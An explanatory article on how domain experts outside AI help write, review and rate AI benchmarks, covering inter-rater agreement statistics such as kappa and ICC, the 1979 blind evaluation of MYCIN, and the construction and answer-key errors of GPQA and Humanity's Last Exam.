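# Involving domain experts outside AI in designing and rating AI benchmarks

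## What outside experts do in a benchmark and how their agreement is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems. A program checks the model's numerical answer to each problem against a stored answer, and the model's score is the share that match. Almost any adult can write such a problem, solve it and see whether a model got it right.

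Scoring is harder when the task is to advise a patient, draft a contract clause or plan a lesson. No stored answer will match every good response, and the people who build language models mostly lack the training to judge which responses are good. So they bring in domain experts, who are people with professional or scholarly competence in the field under test but are not AI researchers. The value of the resulting scores depends a good deal on what those experts did and how far they agreed with one another.

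### Five jobs for an expert

Experts can contribute to a benchmark at five points. The first is choosing what to test. A practising lawyer can say how much of the week goes on reading contracts and how much on arguing in court, and therefore which tasks to include. Experts can then write the tasks, basing them on cases they have handled and keeping the gaps and irrelevant details that real cases have.

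Experts can also write the standard for marking answers. Sometimes this is a reference answer, a model solution to compare with the AI system's. For longer work it is more often a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion is a single statement that an answer meets or fails to meet, such as "tells the patient to stop the drug if a rash appears". Experts may give some criteria more weight than others.

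Experts can check items that other people or language models have written, and remove those with a wrong answer key, two defensible answers or a premise no practitioner would recognise. They can also act as raters, who score answers or compare them. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and says which is better, or that they are equal. Because expert raters are slow and expensive, many builders instead use a model grader, an AI model that scores or compares the answers.

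Few projects use experts for everything. In GDPval, professionals both set and judge the office work, while in HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and a model grader applies them. Mistakes do more damage the earlier they are made. A rater's error affects one mark, but an error in the answer key means every model that answers that question correctly is marked wrong, and a poor choice of tasks can result in a whole benchmark testing work that nobody in the profession does.

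Benchmark developers involve outside experts mainly because AI researchers often cannot tell a correct professional answer from a plausible one. Suppose a model recommends the standard dose of an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The drug is real, the dose appears in textbooks, and the answer reads like a hospital note. A computer scientist has little reason to doubt it, but a physician may see at once that the dose is too high for this patient. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a layperson cannot rely on clumsy wording to spot errors.

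In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of medical benchmarks, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat involving physicians or clinical researchers as a requirement because they consider medicine too specialised and exacting to do without them. This argument is reasonable, but its advocates tend to assert it without testing it. Chen, Yu and colleagues, for example, did not have AI researchers and physicians mark the same answers to see how often the researchers went wrong.

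Reusing an examination is a cheaper way to get expert work. Experts wrote the questions and the answer key, but for human candidates and for another purpose. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

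### How often builders define and justify their tests

The AIME example comes from *Measuring what Matters*, in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark builders state what they are measuring and give reasons to think they measure it. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that were plainly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. For each paper kept, a reviewer filled in a long questionnaire on the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

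Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The review counted 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

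In the conference literature up to 2024, exact matching, the GSM8K method, was by far the most common way of scoring, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. Only 13.0% used human ratings of any kind, expert or not, and 1.8% used them as the sole metric.

The reviewers were specialists in machine learning and language processing. They could check whether a paper on legal reasoning defined the term, but nobody asked a practising lawyer whether the definition was acceptable. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conferences also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those that appear in specialist journals. This omission matters for studying the role of outside experts because some of the largest expert-built benchmarks have come from companies.

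Chen and colleagues examined one profession, medicine, in more depth. From 482 candidate publications they chose 56 medical benchmarks, favouring older ones with many citations and newer ones from leading venues or with an unusual task. They scored each benchmark against 46 criteria, which they call MedCheck, giving 0 for a criterion not met, 1 for one partly met and 2 for one fully met. A language model drafted the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected them.

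The benchmarks did badly on clinical grounding:

- Half of them (28) followed no formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases.
- 31 had no clear data audit or expert review.
- 30 gave a convincing account of how well their content covered the medical field they claimed to cover.
- 21 used scenarios that closely resembled real practice.
- One offered data on whether its scores went along with performance in the clinic.

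Chen and colleagues put this down to an "academic-first, clinical-second" mindset, in which developers reach for exam questions because they are easy to get.

The scoring may make the benchmarks look somewhat worse than they are, because the annotators worked only from public documents, gave 0 where those documents didn't mention something and chose the lower score where they were vague. A team that had consulted a dozen doctors but never written it down would count as having consulted none. This probably matters for the figure on expert review. It matters much less for the finding that only one benchmark had clinical data, since a team that had shown its scores to track clinical performance would be unlikely to leave that out.

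### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. For expert marking, the most important part of reliability is inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give an answer the same score, or how close their scores are. Validity is how well the score reflects the real requirement. Marks can be reliable without being valid. For example, two examiners who both give high marks to long answers will agree almost perfectly, even though their marks measure length instead of the real requirement.

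Poor reliability limits validity, because a mark that depends on who happened to read the answer cannot closely follow the answer's quality. Good reliability does not guarantee validity, however. Experts sometimes disagree because their profession has not settled the question, and training them to agree in those cases would make their marks more uniform but no more correct.

Content validity and construct validity are two of several parts of validity, and they are easy to confuse. Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover what the task or job requires. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as the overarching concept and content validity as one factor in it.

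A panel of physicians can judge the content validity of a "clinical reasoning" benchmark made up of written cases by checking whether the cases test skills such as taking a history, choosing a test, and dropping a first diagnosis when the results come back. But if the model under test was trained on those same cases and their solutions, a high score may reflect memory. The benchmark would then lose construct validity even though its content validity is unchanged. The physicians cannot detect this by reviewing the cases, because the problem lies in how the model arrives at its answers.

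Construct validity therefore needs evidence from outside the test, and the most persuasive kind shows that scores predict performance elsewhere. Chen and colleagues looked for such evidence on a small scale to support their own checklist, MedCheck. They took three benchmarks with high, middling and low MedCheck scores, ran three models on each, and compared the results with the same models' results on 100 diagnostic problems from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, a medical journal series. Results on the benchmark with the highest MedCheck score correlated most closely with results on the journal cases (0.995), and results on the lowest-scoring benchmark correlated least closely (0.932). Each correlation rests on only three models, so the differences between them mean very little. The journal cases are also written problems, and answering them differs from caring for patients.

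### Cohen's kappa

Reliability is easier to measure than validity, and benchmark papers report it more often. The simplest measure is raw agreement. If two physicians mark 100 answers as pass or fail and give the same mark to 80 of them, their raw agreement is 80%.

Some of that is luck. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s that raters who do not know the right answer, and merely guess, will still agree some of the time. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, takes the expected luck away:

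$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave passes and fails at their usual rate without reading the answers. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

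Suppose each physician passes 75% of the answers. By chance alone, they would both pass an answer 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both fail it 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 62.5%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375, or about 0.47. Although the physicians agree on 80% of the answers, their agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

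Chance agreement rises as more of the answers get the same mark, so raw agreement overstates how consistent raters are when most answers pass. In the table, raw agreement stays at 80 answers out of 100 and only the two raters' leniency changes.

| Each rater passes | Both pass | Both fail | Raters differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 75 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 62.5% | 0.47 |
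| 90 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

If two raters grade the same 100 answers and each fails ten, with no failures in common, their raw agreement is still 80%. Yet they disagree completely about which answers are bad, which is the only question of much interest. Benchmark builders encounter this problem more often as models improve, because good models produce few failures and most of the measured agreement comes from easy passes.

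Real ratings can be more extreme than those in the table. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 observations from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.027. On five other items, every rater gave every observation the same rating, so kappa was undefined because the ratings didn't vary.

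Those raters' low kappa arises largely because almost every rating fell on the same side, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so it doesn't show that they rated badly. *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) lists kappa's dependence on how common a finding is as one of its limitations. Two benchmarks with the same kappa may have raters of different quality if one has many failing answers and the other has few. To judge the raters, a reader needs the raw agreement and the pass rate as well as the kappa.

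The two reviews of benchmarks faced the same problem, since their findings also rest on people's judgement. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code 46 of the papers they reviewed, chosen at random. They corrected for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's but sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers. Across 30 questions, the reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524.

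They agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper had defined what it measured. This was a yes-or-no question with chance agreement of 50%, so kappa was only 0.073. They also agreed 53.7% of the time on whether the authors had assessed the validity of their benchmark, but kappa was 0.305, which corresponds to three possible answers and chance agreement of one third.

The review's best-known numbers, the 78.2% of papers with a definition and the 53.4% with a justification, come from these questions. Different reviewers might well have produced different percentages, so it is safer to read them as "most" and "about half". The disagreement is also a warning about expert panels in general, because these reviewers were specialists working in their own field from a written codebook, and they could barely agree on whether a paper gave a definition.

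Chen and colleagues report a much better Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 among their three annotators. A calibration meeting to settle what the criteria meant probably helped. But the figure comes from five benchmarks that all three scored, and a single annotator scored most of the collection.

### Intraclass correlation

Kappa in its basic form suits marks that fall into categories. When experts score answers on a scale, such as 0 to 20, researchers more often report an intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from error.

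*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates reliability with invented measurements of how far six people can bend a joint in the lower back. Two of the readings are exactly right and four are off by 4 degrees, some too high and some too low. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43, which means that less than half of the variance in the readings comes from real differences between people.

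Reliability depends on how much the people being measured differ, as well as on the measurement errors. With the same errors in a group whose true values varied far more, with a variance of 100, reliability would be 100 / 112.8, or 0.89. In a group of near-identical people, it would fall towards zero. Experts who score uniformly good answers can therefore have a low ICC even though their marks never differ by more than about a point. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters where possible. Under those conditions, they call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, and they apply these labels to the confidence interval around the estimate.

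There are ten forms of ICC, and they can give different results for the same data. For example, one physician might give four answers 10, 12, 15 and 17 out of 20, while a stricter colleague gives them 7, 9, 12 and 14, always three points lower. An ICC for consistency ignores this constant gap and is 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement counts it as error and is 0.68. The consistency figure may be good enough for ranking AI models, provided that both physicians mark every model. If the strict physician marks one company's model and the lenient one marks another's, the three-point gap between the physicians becomes part of the difference between the models' scores.

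The ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater's marks or the average of several raters' marks, because averaging cancels some of the error. If a single expert's marks have an ICC of 0.50, the mean of three such experts' marks has an ICC of 0.75. A builder who measures agreement with three raters but then has only one expert mark each answer should report the single-rater ICC. A high ICC from a hand-picked panel doesn't automatically apply to the rest of the profession. Koo and Li reserve that inference for raters drawn at random from the wider group.

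## Infectious-disease specialists rate the MYCIN program, 1979

Experts outside AI were rating the advice of AI programs long before language models existed. In 1972 physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for severe infections. Most of its medical knowledge was in if-then rules, eventually about 450, which the team drew from infectious-disease specialists, journal articles and hospital records. For example, a rule might count rod-shaped bacteria of a certain type in a badly burned patient's blood as weak evidence for a particular species. MYCIN prompted the doctor for the facts its rules required, usually 50 or 60. It then weighed the evidence for the organisms on its list of 120 and recommended drugs to cover the likely ones.

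A doctor often has to treat a severe infection a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism, and good specialists choose different treatments in the meantime. The Stanford team therefore had no answer key, so it asked specialists to judge MYCIN's advice.

### Two evaluations in which the raters knew

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), describes three such tests. Edward Shortliffe ran the first for his 1974 dissertation, using 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Five Stanford specialists each put one case through MYCIN and then read printouts of the other 14, commenting on the program's choice of organisms and drugs. They approved of just under 75% of its advice, but complained that they could not get a clear sense of a patient from a printout. Critics also objected that raters from Stanford would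 share the local prescribing habits.

For the second test, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five raters from Stanford and five from other centres, paid them a little, and gave them copies of 15 patients' charts. Some raters took more than a year to return the forms. The approval rate was again about 75%, although the team had improved the program considerably since the first test.

In both tests, the raters knew they were judging a computer program, and the team suspected that the raters held it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. The clearest evidence is a comment from the second test, in which a rater who had not seen the patient doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and added that one would have to see such a patient to judge. Nobody measured the size of this bias. Doing so would have required raters to mark the same advice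 both with and without knowing its source.

The team also did not know what a good score would be. They had hoped for approval in at least 90% of cases before letting doctors use the program. Without ratings of human specialists' performance for comparison, they could not tell whether the 25% disapproval came from MYCIN's mistakes or from differences of opinion among the raters.

### The blind test

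The third test dealt with both problems by hiding the program among human prescribers. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), first published in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes the test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its rules on meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) picked ten patients from a county hospital's old charts. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with one to three viral infections and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous infection. The researchers then summarized each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital stay up to the point of treatment.

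The researchers ran MYCIN on these summaries without changing the program. They also gave the summaries to eight people at Stanford who had no part in the project: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a senior medical student. All eight could use reference books and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had received, each case had ten prescriptions.

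Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, rated the prescriptions. The prescriptions arrived in random order and in a standard format, and the raters did not know that a computer had produced any of them. Raters were to write down their own treatment first and then put each prescription into one of three categories:

- **Equivalent:** the same as the rater's own choice or interchangeable with it, such as one close relative of penicillin in place of another.
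- **Acceptable alternative:** a different choice that the rater could accept.
- **Not acceptable:** a choice that the rater considered wrong or inappropriate.

Yu and colleagues counted the first two categories as acceptable. They also checked each prescription against the organism that the laboratory eventually found.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
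|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

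MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the raters valued all ten prescribers equally (p < 0.01), but the group included a student at 30%, so the test does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, makes the more cautious claim that the outside specialists disagreed with MYCIN no more often than they did with Stanford's own experts.

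Ten cases is also a small sample. Yu and colleagues kept it small because every rater had to study ten complicated patients and judge 100 prescriptions.

In three cases, a majority of the raters did not approve MYCIN's recommendation. Each time, the program recommended penicillin alone, which would have worked against the organism the patient turned out to have, but many raters preferred to start with two drugs. One of these cases was a meningococcal infection. Four raters had prescribed penicillin alone themselves and the other four rejected it, and the tie counted against the program.

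MYCIN scored lower with blinded raters than the 75% it had received from raters who knew what they were judging. The disease was different and the physician had chosen hard cases, so the drop does not measure bias in either direction. Having human scores to compare with the program's was probably more useful than blinding. If specialists at a leading hospital get between 42.5% and 62.5% from their peers, a target of 90% for a program is unrealistic.

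The format helped the blinding work, because a short list of drugs gives few clues to its author. The author is harder to disguise in longer work, such as the office documents that professionals compare blind in GDPval.

### How far the specialists disagreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the Stanford group, reanalyzed the 800 ratings to measure how often the raters agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives his results. Averaged over every possible pair of the eight raters, the two gave the same verdict, acceptable or not, 59.1% of the time. The raters judged prescriptions acceptable 53.5% of the time overall, so chance agreement would be about 50% and Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.18. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, between three and five of the eight raters approved, so there was no two-thirds majority either way.

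Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement. He found it spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers. Differences in the raters' leniency explained little of it, since pairs with similar leniency agreed hardly any more often than pairs that differed. He also found faint signs of two schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much of it.

Carelessness explains little of it either. Raters contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings, either by rejecting a prescription identical to their own (15 times) or by rating the same treatment differently when it came from different prescribers (22 times). Some of these contradictions may have occurred because the form showed doses as well as drugs. Raters were supposed to judge acceptability on the choice of drugs alone, but apparently did not always do so.

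This much disagreement weakens the comparison between MYCIN and the specialists. As Letsinger pointed out, if raters agree only as often as they disagree, every prescriber's total tends towards 40 out of 80, however good the prescriptions are. Seven of the ten prescribers scored between 44 and 52. MYCIN's and the faculty's scores may therefore be close partly because of noise, although the student's score of 24 shows that the ratings still reflected a large difference in skill.

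The 800 judgements also included repeats, because the ten prescribers produced an average of only 4.2 different treatments per case. Two raters who differed over a treatment that several prescribers chose counted as disagreeing once for each of those prescribers.

Finally, Letsinger assessed the raters as prescribers. When a rater's own treatment matched one on the list, Letsinger could see how the other seven had judged it. By this measure the raters averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than any of the original ten prescribers, including MYCIN. The national panel was not clearly more expert than the Stanford faculty, since three of the five faculty specialists would have qualified for it. The chapter suggests that the list may have reminded some raters of treatments they had overlooked, because they could turn the page and read the ten prescriptions before committing to their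 own.

The 59.1% applies to hard cases. In six of the ten, the first microscope examination of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so the prescribers had to rely on the clinical picture. Yu and colleagues thought routine cases would have produced more consensus. That is likely, but routine cases would also have made it harder to distinguish a specialist from a student.

### Acceptable to most experts as the meaning of correct

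*The Problem of Evaluation* gives two reasons for not relying on later events to define a correct prescription. First, suppose that MYCIN's prescription covers four likely bacteria and the laboratory later finds a rare fifth one that no expert would have expected. It is hard to call that prescription a mistake. Second, the patient's recovery is a poor guide, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve despite the wrong drug.

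Another reason is that specialists consider the risks of extra drugs, including side effects and further infections, which a check against the laboratory result doesn't account for. In the results table, faculty specialist 5 never missed a treatable organism, yet the raters accepted only 42.5% of that doctor's prescriptions. Faculty specialist 1 missed one and scored 62.5%. A doctor can cover almost any organism by prescribing enough drugs, and the physicians who treated the patients did something like this. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

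The team's main standard was the judgement of experts who had the same information as the program. MYCIN was "correct" if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. Since the experts disagreed with one another, "correct" had to mean acceptable to most of them. The three-way scale suited this standard well because a rater could accept a treatment without preferring it. Giving credit only for matching the rater's own choice would have penalised every reasonable alternative.

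This standard cannot show that a program is better than its raters. If most specialists share a mistaken habit, a program that avoids it loses marks. The standard also goes out of date. For one of the ten patients, support for the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Within five years of the study, a new generation of antibiotics had changed how doctors treated several common infections, so the same panel might no longer have accepted a prescription that most of its members approved in 1979.

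Researchers still use agreement with specialists to assess antibiotic advice. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists*, a study of bloodstream infections in Lima, found a kappa of 0.78 between the OneChoice program and infectious-disease specialists, and 0.61 between the program and other physicians. Both are much higher than the rough estimate of 0.18 among MYCIN's raters, but the tasks are too different to conclude that specialists now agree more.

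### Why doctors never used it

The Stanford team intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing it in 1978. Some of the reasons had little to do with the program's merits: two of the project's physicians were leaving Stanford, money for extending the medical rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on something new.

According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, the deciding factor was the team's expectation that doctors would reject the program. Most physicians were satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer dozens of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30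 minutes to an hour. The doctor also could not enter a crucial finding until MYCIN prompted for it. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that few hospitals could afford a computer able to run the program, and that meningitis and blood infections were too narrow a range to justify the expense.

None of this could affect the ratings, because the eight specialists saw a finished prescription based on a summary that other people had prepared. They could not judge how much effort it took to enter the facts into the machine, whether a busy doctor would consult it, or whether patients would do better if doctors did. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the program's acceptability, cost, legal position and effect on patient care remained to be studied.

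In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what they would require of a program that gave medical advice. Respondents scored 15 possible requirements from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice averaged highest, at 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45.

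The last two items asked about perfection, so physicians could score them low and still care about accuracy. More than half the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing and were probably more sympathetic to it than most doctors. Still, the blind test could not assess the two requirements they ranked highest, because its raters saw neither MYCIN's explanations nor the program itself.

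The team's next medical program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy. Its designers began by studying how information moved through the clinic. Physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic started using it on a limited scale in May 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the doctor would have filled in by hand.

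## Academics write exam questions: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

MYCIN's raters disagreed partly because several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient. Benchmark builders can avoid this by choosing questions with a single right answer. From 2023, several groups recruited academics to write such questions, first ones too hard for educated outsiders and later ones too hard for the best models. A program or a model grader can mark the answers in seconds, so the experts spend nearly all their time writing and checking the questions.

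### GPQA sets experts against outsiders

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They wanted material for research on how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, and so they needed questions that a clever outsider could not settle by searching the web. The main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The questions went through four steps:

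1. A specialist who held a PhD or was working towards one wrote the question, the options and an explanation of the right answer.
2. Another specialist in the field answered it and criticised it, and the writer could then revise it.
3. A further specialist answered the revised version.
4. Skilled people from other fields, such as a physicist given a chemistry question, tried it with full access to the web.

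Question writers earned a bonus for each expert who answered correctly and another for each non-expert who failed. A writer whose answer key was wrong would usually lose the first bonus, and one whose question was easy would lose the second. The experts and non-experts also earned more for correct answers, which gave the non-experts a reason to keep searching.

The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material. The non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25%.

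An expert can get a question wrong because the question is faulty or because the expert made a mistake. To tell which, Rein and colleagues then showed the experts the writer's answer and explanation, and some experts recognised a clear mistake of their own. Discounting those mistakes raises the experts' accuracy to 74%, which is also a rough estimate of the share of questions with a sound answer. The estimate could be too high, because some experts may accept a confident explanation too readily, or too low, because others may keep disputing a good question that falls outside their specialty.

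Most AI developers report results on a smaller set, GPQA Diamond. It has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This is a good defence against errors in the answer key, because a question with a wrong key would be included only if both experts picked the same wrong option as its writer. But neither group's results on these questions make a fair human baseline, since Rein and colleagues used those results to choose the questions.

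### Recruiting for Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models improved quickly. Models also passed 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, gives the MMLU scores as the reason for building a harder test.

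The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran the project with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two organisations opened it to anyone with suitable expertise instead of hiring a panel. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They also offered co-authorship to anyone whose question made the final set. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

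Each question first had to be too hard for several leading models. All of them had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and together they could do no better than guessing on a multiple-choice question. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Human review began only at this point. In the first round, reviewers with a graduate degree in the field scored the questions against a rubric and sent comments to the writers. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers accepted or rejected the remaining questions. Reviewers did not have to verify a writer's full reasoning if that would take longer than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to notice ambiguous wording or a missing unit, but often too little to check the answer to a question meant to require specialist knowledge.

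The organisers released 2,700 questions in early 2025 and kept a private set back. They then paid the public to report errors until 21 March. They also hand-checked questions that a model with web search got right and the same kind of model without search got wrong, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. After replacing some questions, they finalised the public set at 2,500 in April 2025, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

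### Why the filter collects wrong answer keys

Keeping only questions that models fail selects for wrong answer keys as well as difficulty, because a model that answers correctly when the key is wrong counts as having failed.

Suppose academics submit 1,000 questions and 40 of them, or 4%, have a wrong key. At least one model answers 85% of the 960 sound questions correctly, so the filter removes those and keeps the other 144. If no model gives the mistaken answer in a wrong key, all 40 faulty questions also survive and make up 22% of the 184 that remain. The filter alone has raised the error rate more than fivefold. The 4% is invented, but the share of submissions that survive in this example, about 18%, is close to the actual 19% for Humanity's Last Exam (13,000 out of 70,000).

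In general, if a share $e$ of submissions has a wrong key and models solve a share $a$ of the sound ones, the share of survivors with a wrong key is

$$e' = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem gets worse as the models used for filtering improve:

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share of faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 960 | 40 | 4% |
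| 50% | 480 | 40 | 8% |
| 85% | 144 | 40 | 22% |
| 95% | 48 | 40 | 45% |

Models sometimes agree with a wrong answer key, either by luck on a multiple-choice question or because they share the writer's misconception, so the real effect is somewhat weaker. Reviewers also remove some of the faulty questions, but the share they have to find is far higher than the original 4%, and they are most likely to miss questions that come with a plausible explanation.

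The later check for easily found answers probably also favored questions with wrong answer keys. A model with web search has a good chance of finding a correct answer that the literature confirms, which makes the question a candidate for removal. Searching doesn't help the model match a key that contradicts the literature, so a question with such a key stays.

GPQA also selected questions by failure, since it paid writers more when non-experts got a question wrong, but it required a second specialist to solve the question without seeing the answer. Humanity's Last Exam did not require this check before accepting a question. Its prizes made this omission worse, because a contributor whose question stumped the models had little reason to look for a mistake in it.

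Filtering on particular models also makes scores harder to compare. The organisers threw out the questions those models could answer, so those models start near zero, while a model from another company isn't put at this disadvantage. Scores below 10% when the benchmark came out were therefore partly a result of this filtering, and they are weaker evidence than they seem of how far models were behind experts.

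### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that contain no images. Its staff had tested their own agents on these questions and found some of the official answers puzzling. They used a literature agent called Crow and independent specialists to compare each answer and its reasoning with published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). They found that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points) and supported about 50%. The remaining answers, about 20%, depended on interpretation.

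One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and each lasted about a millisecond. Chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature and unusually reactive for its group, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would be marked wrong, even though most chemists would consider that answer more sensible.

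FutureHouse blamed the errors on the requirement that leading models fail each question and on the light review. The numerical example above shows how these could produce an error rate of this size, but not that they did. The audit also has weaknesses, because a published paper that contradicts an answer may be wrong, and FutureHouse relied partly on an AI agent of the kind it develops.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They reported an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the benchmark overall, and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions like the ones FutureHouse had examined. They attributed much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% to the number of reviewers. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, their figure for those subjects rises to 25%.

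They preferred several reviewers because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that showed the answer was right. They also argued that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

The first point is convincing and applies to expert review generally, because a specialist who rejects an answer may not know enough. The second is more problematic for a benchmark. If only the contributor has seen the evidence, a question may be unsuitable for an exam even if its answer is correct. Nobody else can tell an original finding from a mistake, and a model that has never seen the experiment has no fair way to arrive at the answer.

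Even if only about 15% of the answer keys are wrong, as the organisers' lower figure suggests, a model that always gave the true answer would score around 85%. To score higher, it would have to reproduce the writers' mistakes, which it could do by memorising the published answers. The actual limit could be higher, because disagreement with a key doesn't always mean the key is wrong.

### Cleaned versions

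Several groups have since produced their own corrected sets. FutureHouse released its vetted questions as HLE Bio/Chem Gold (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They first validated the questions and then repaired faulty ones, classifying the errors by type so that other researchers could see what they had changed and why.

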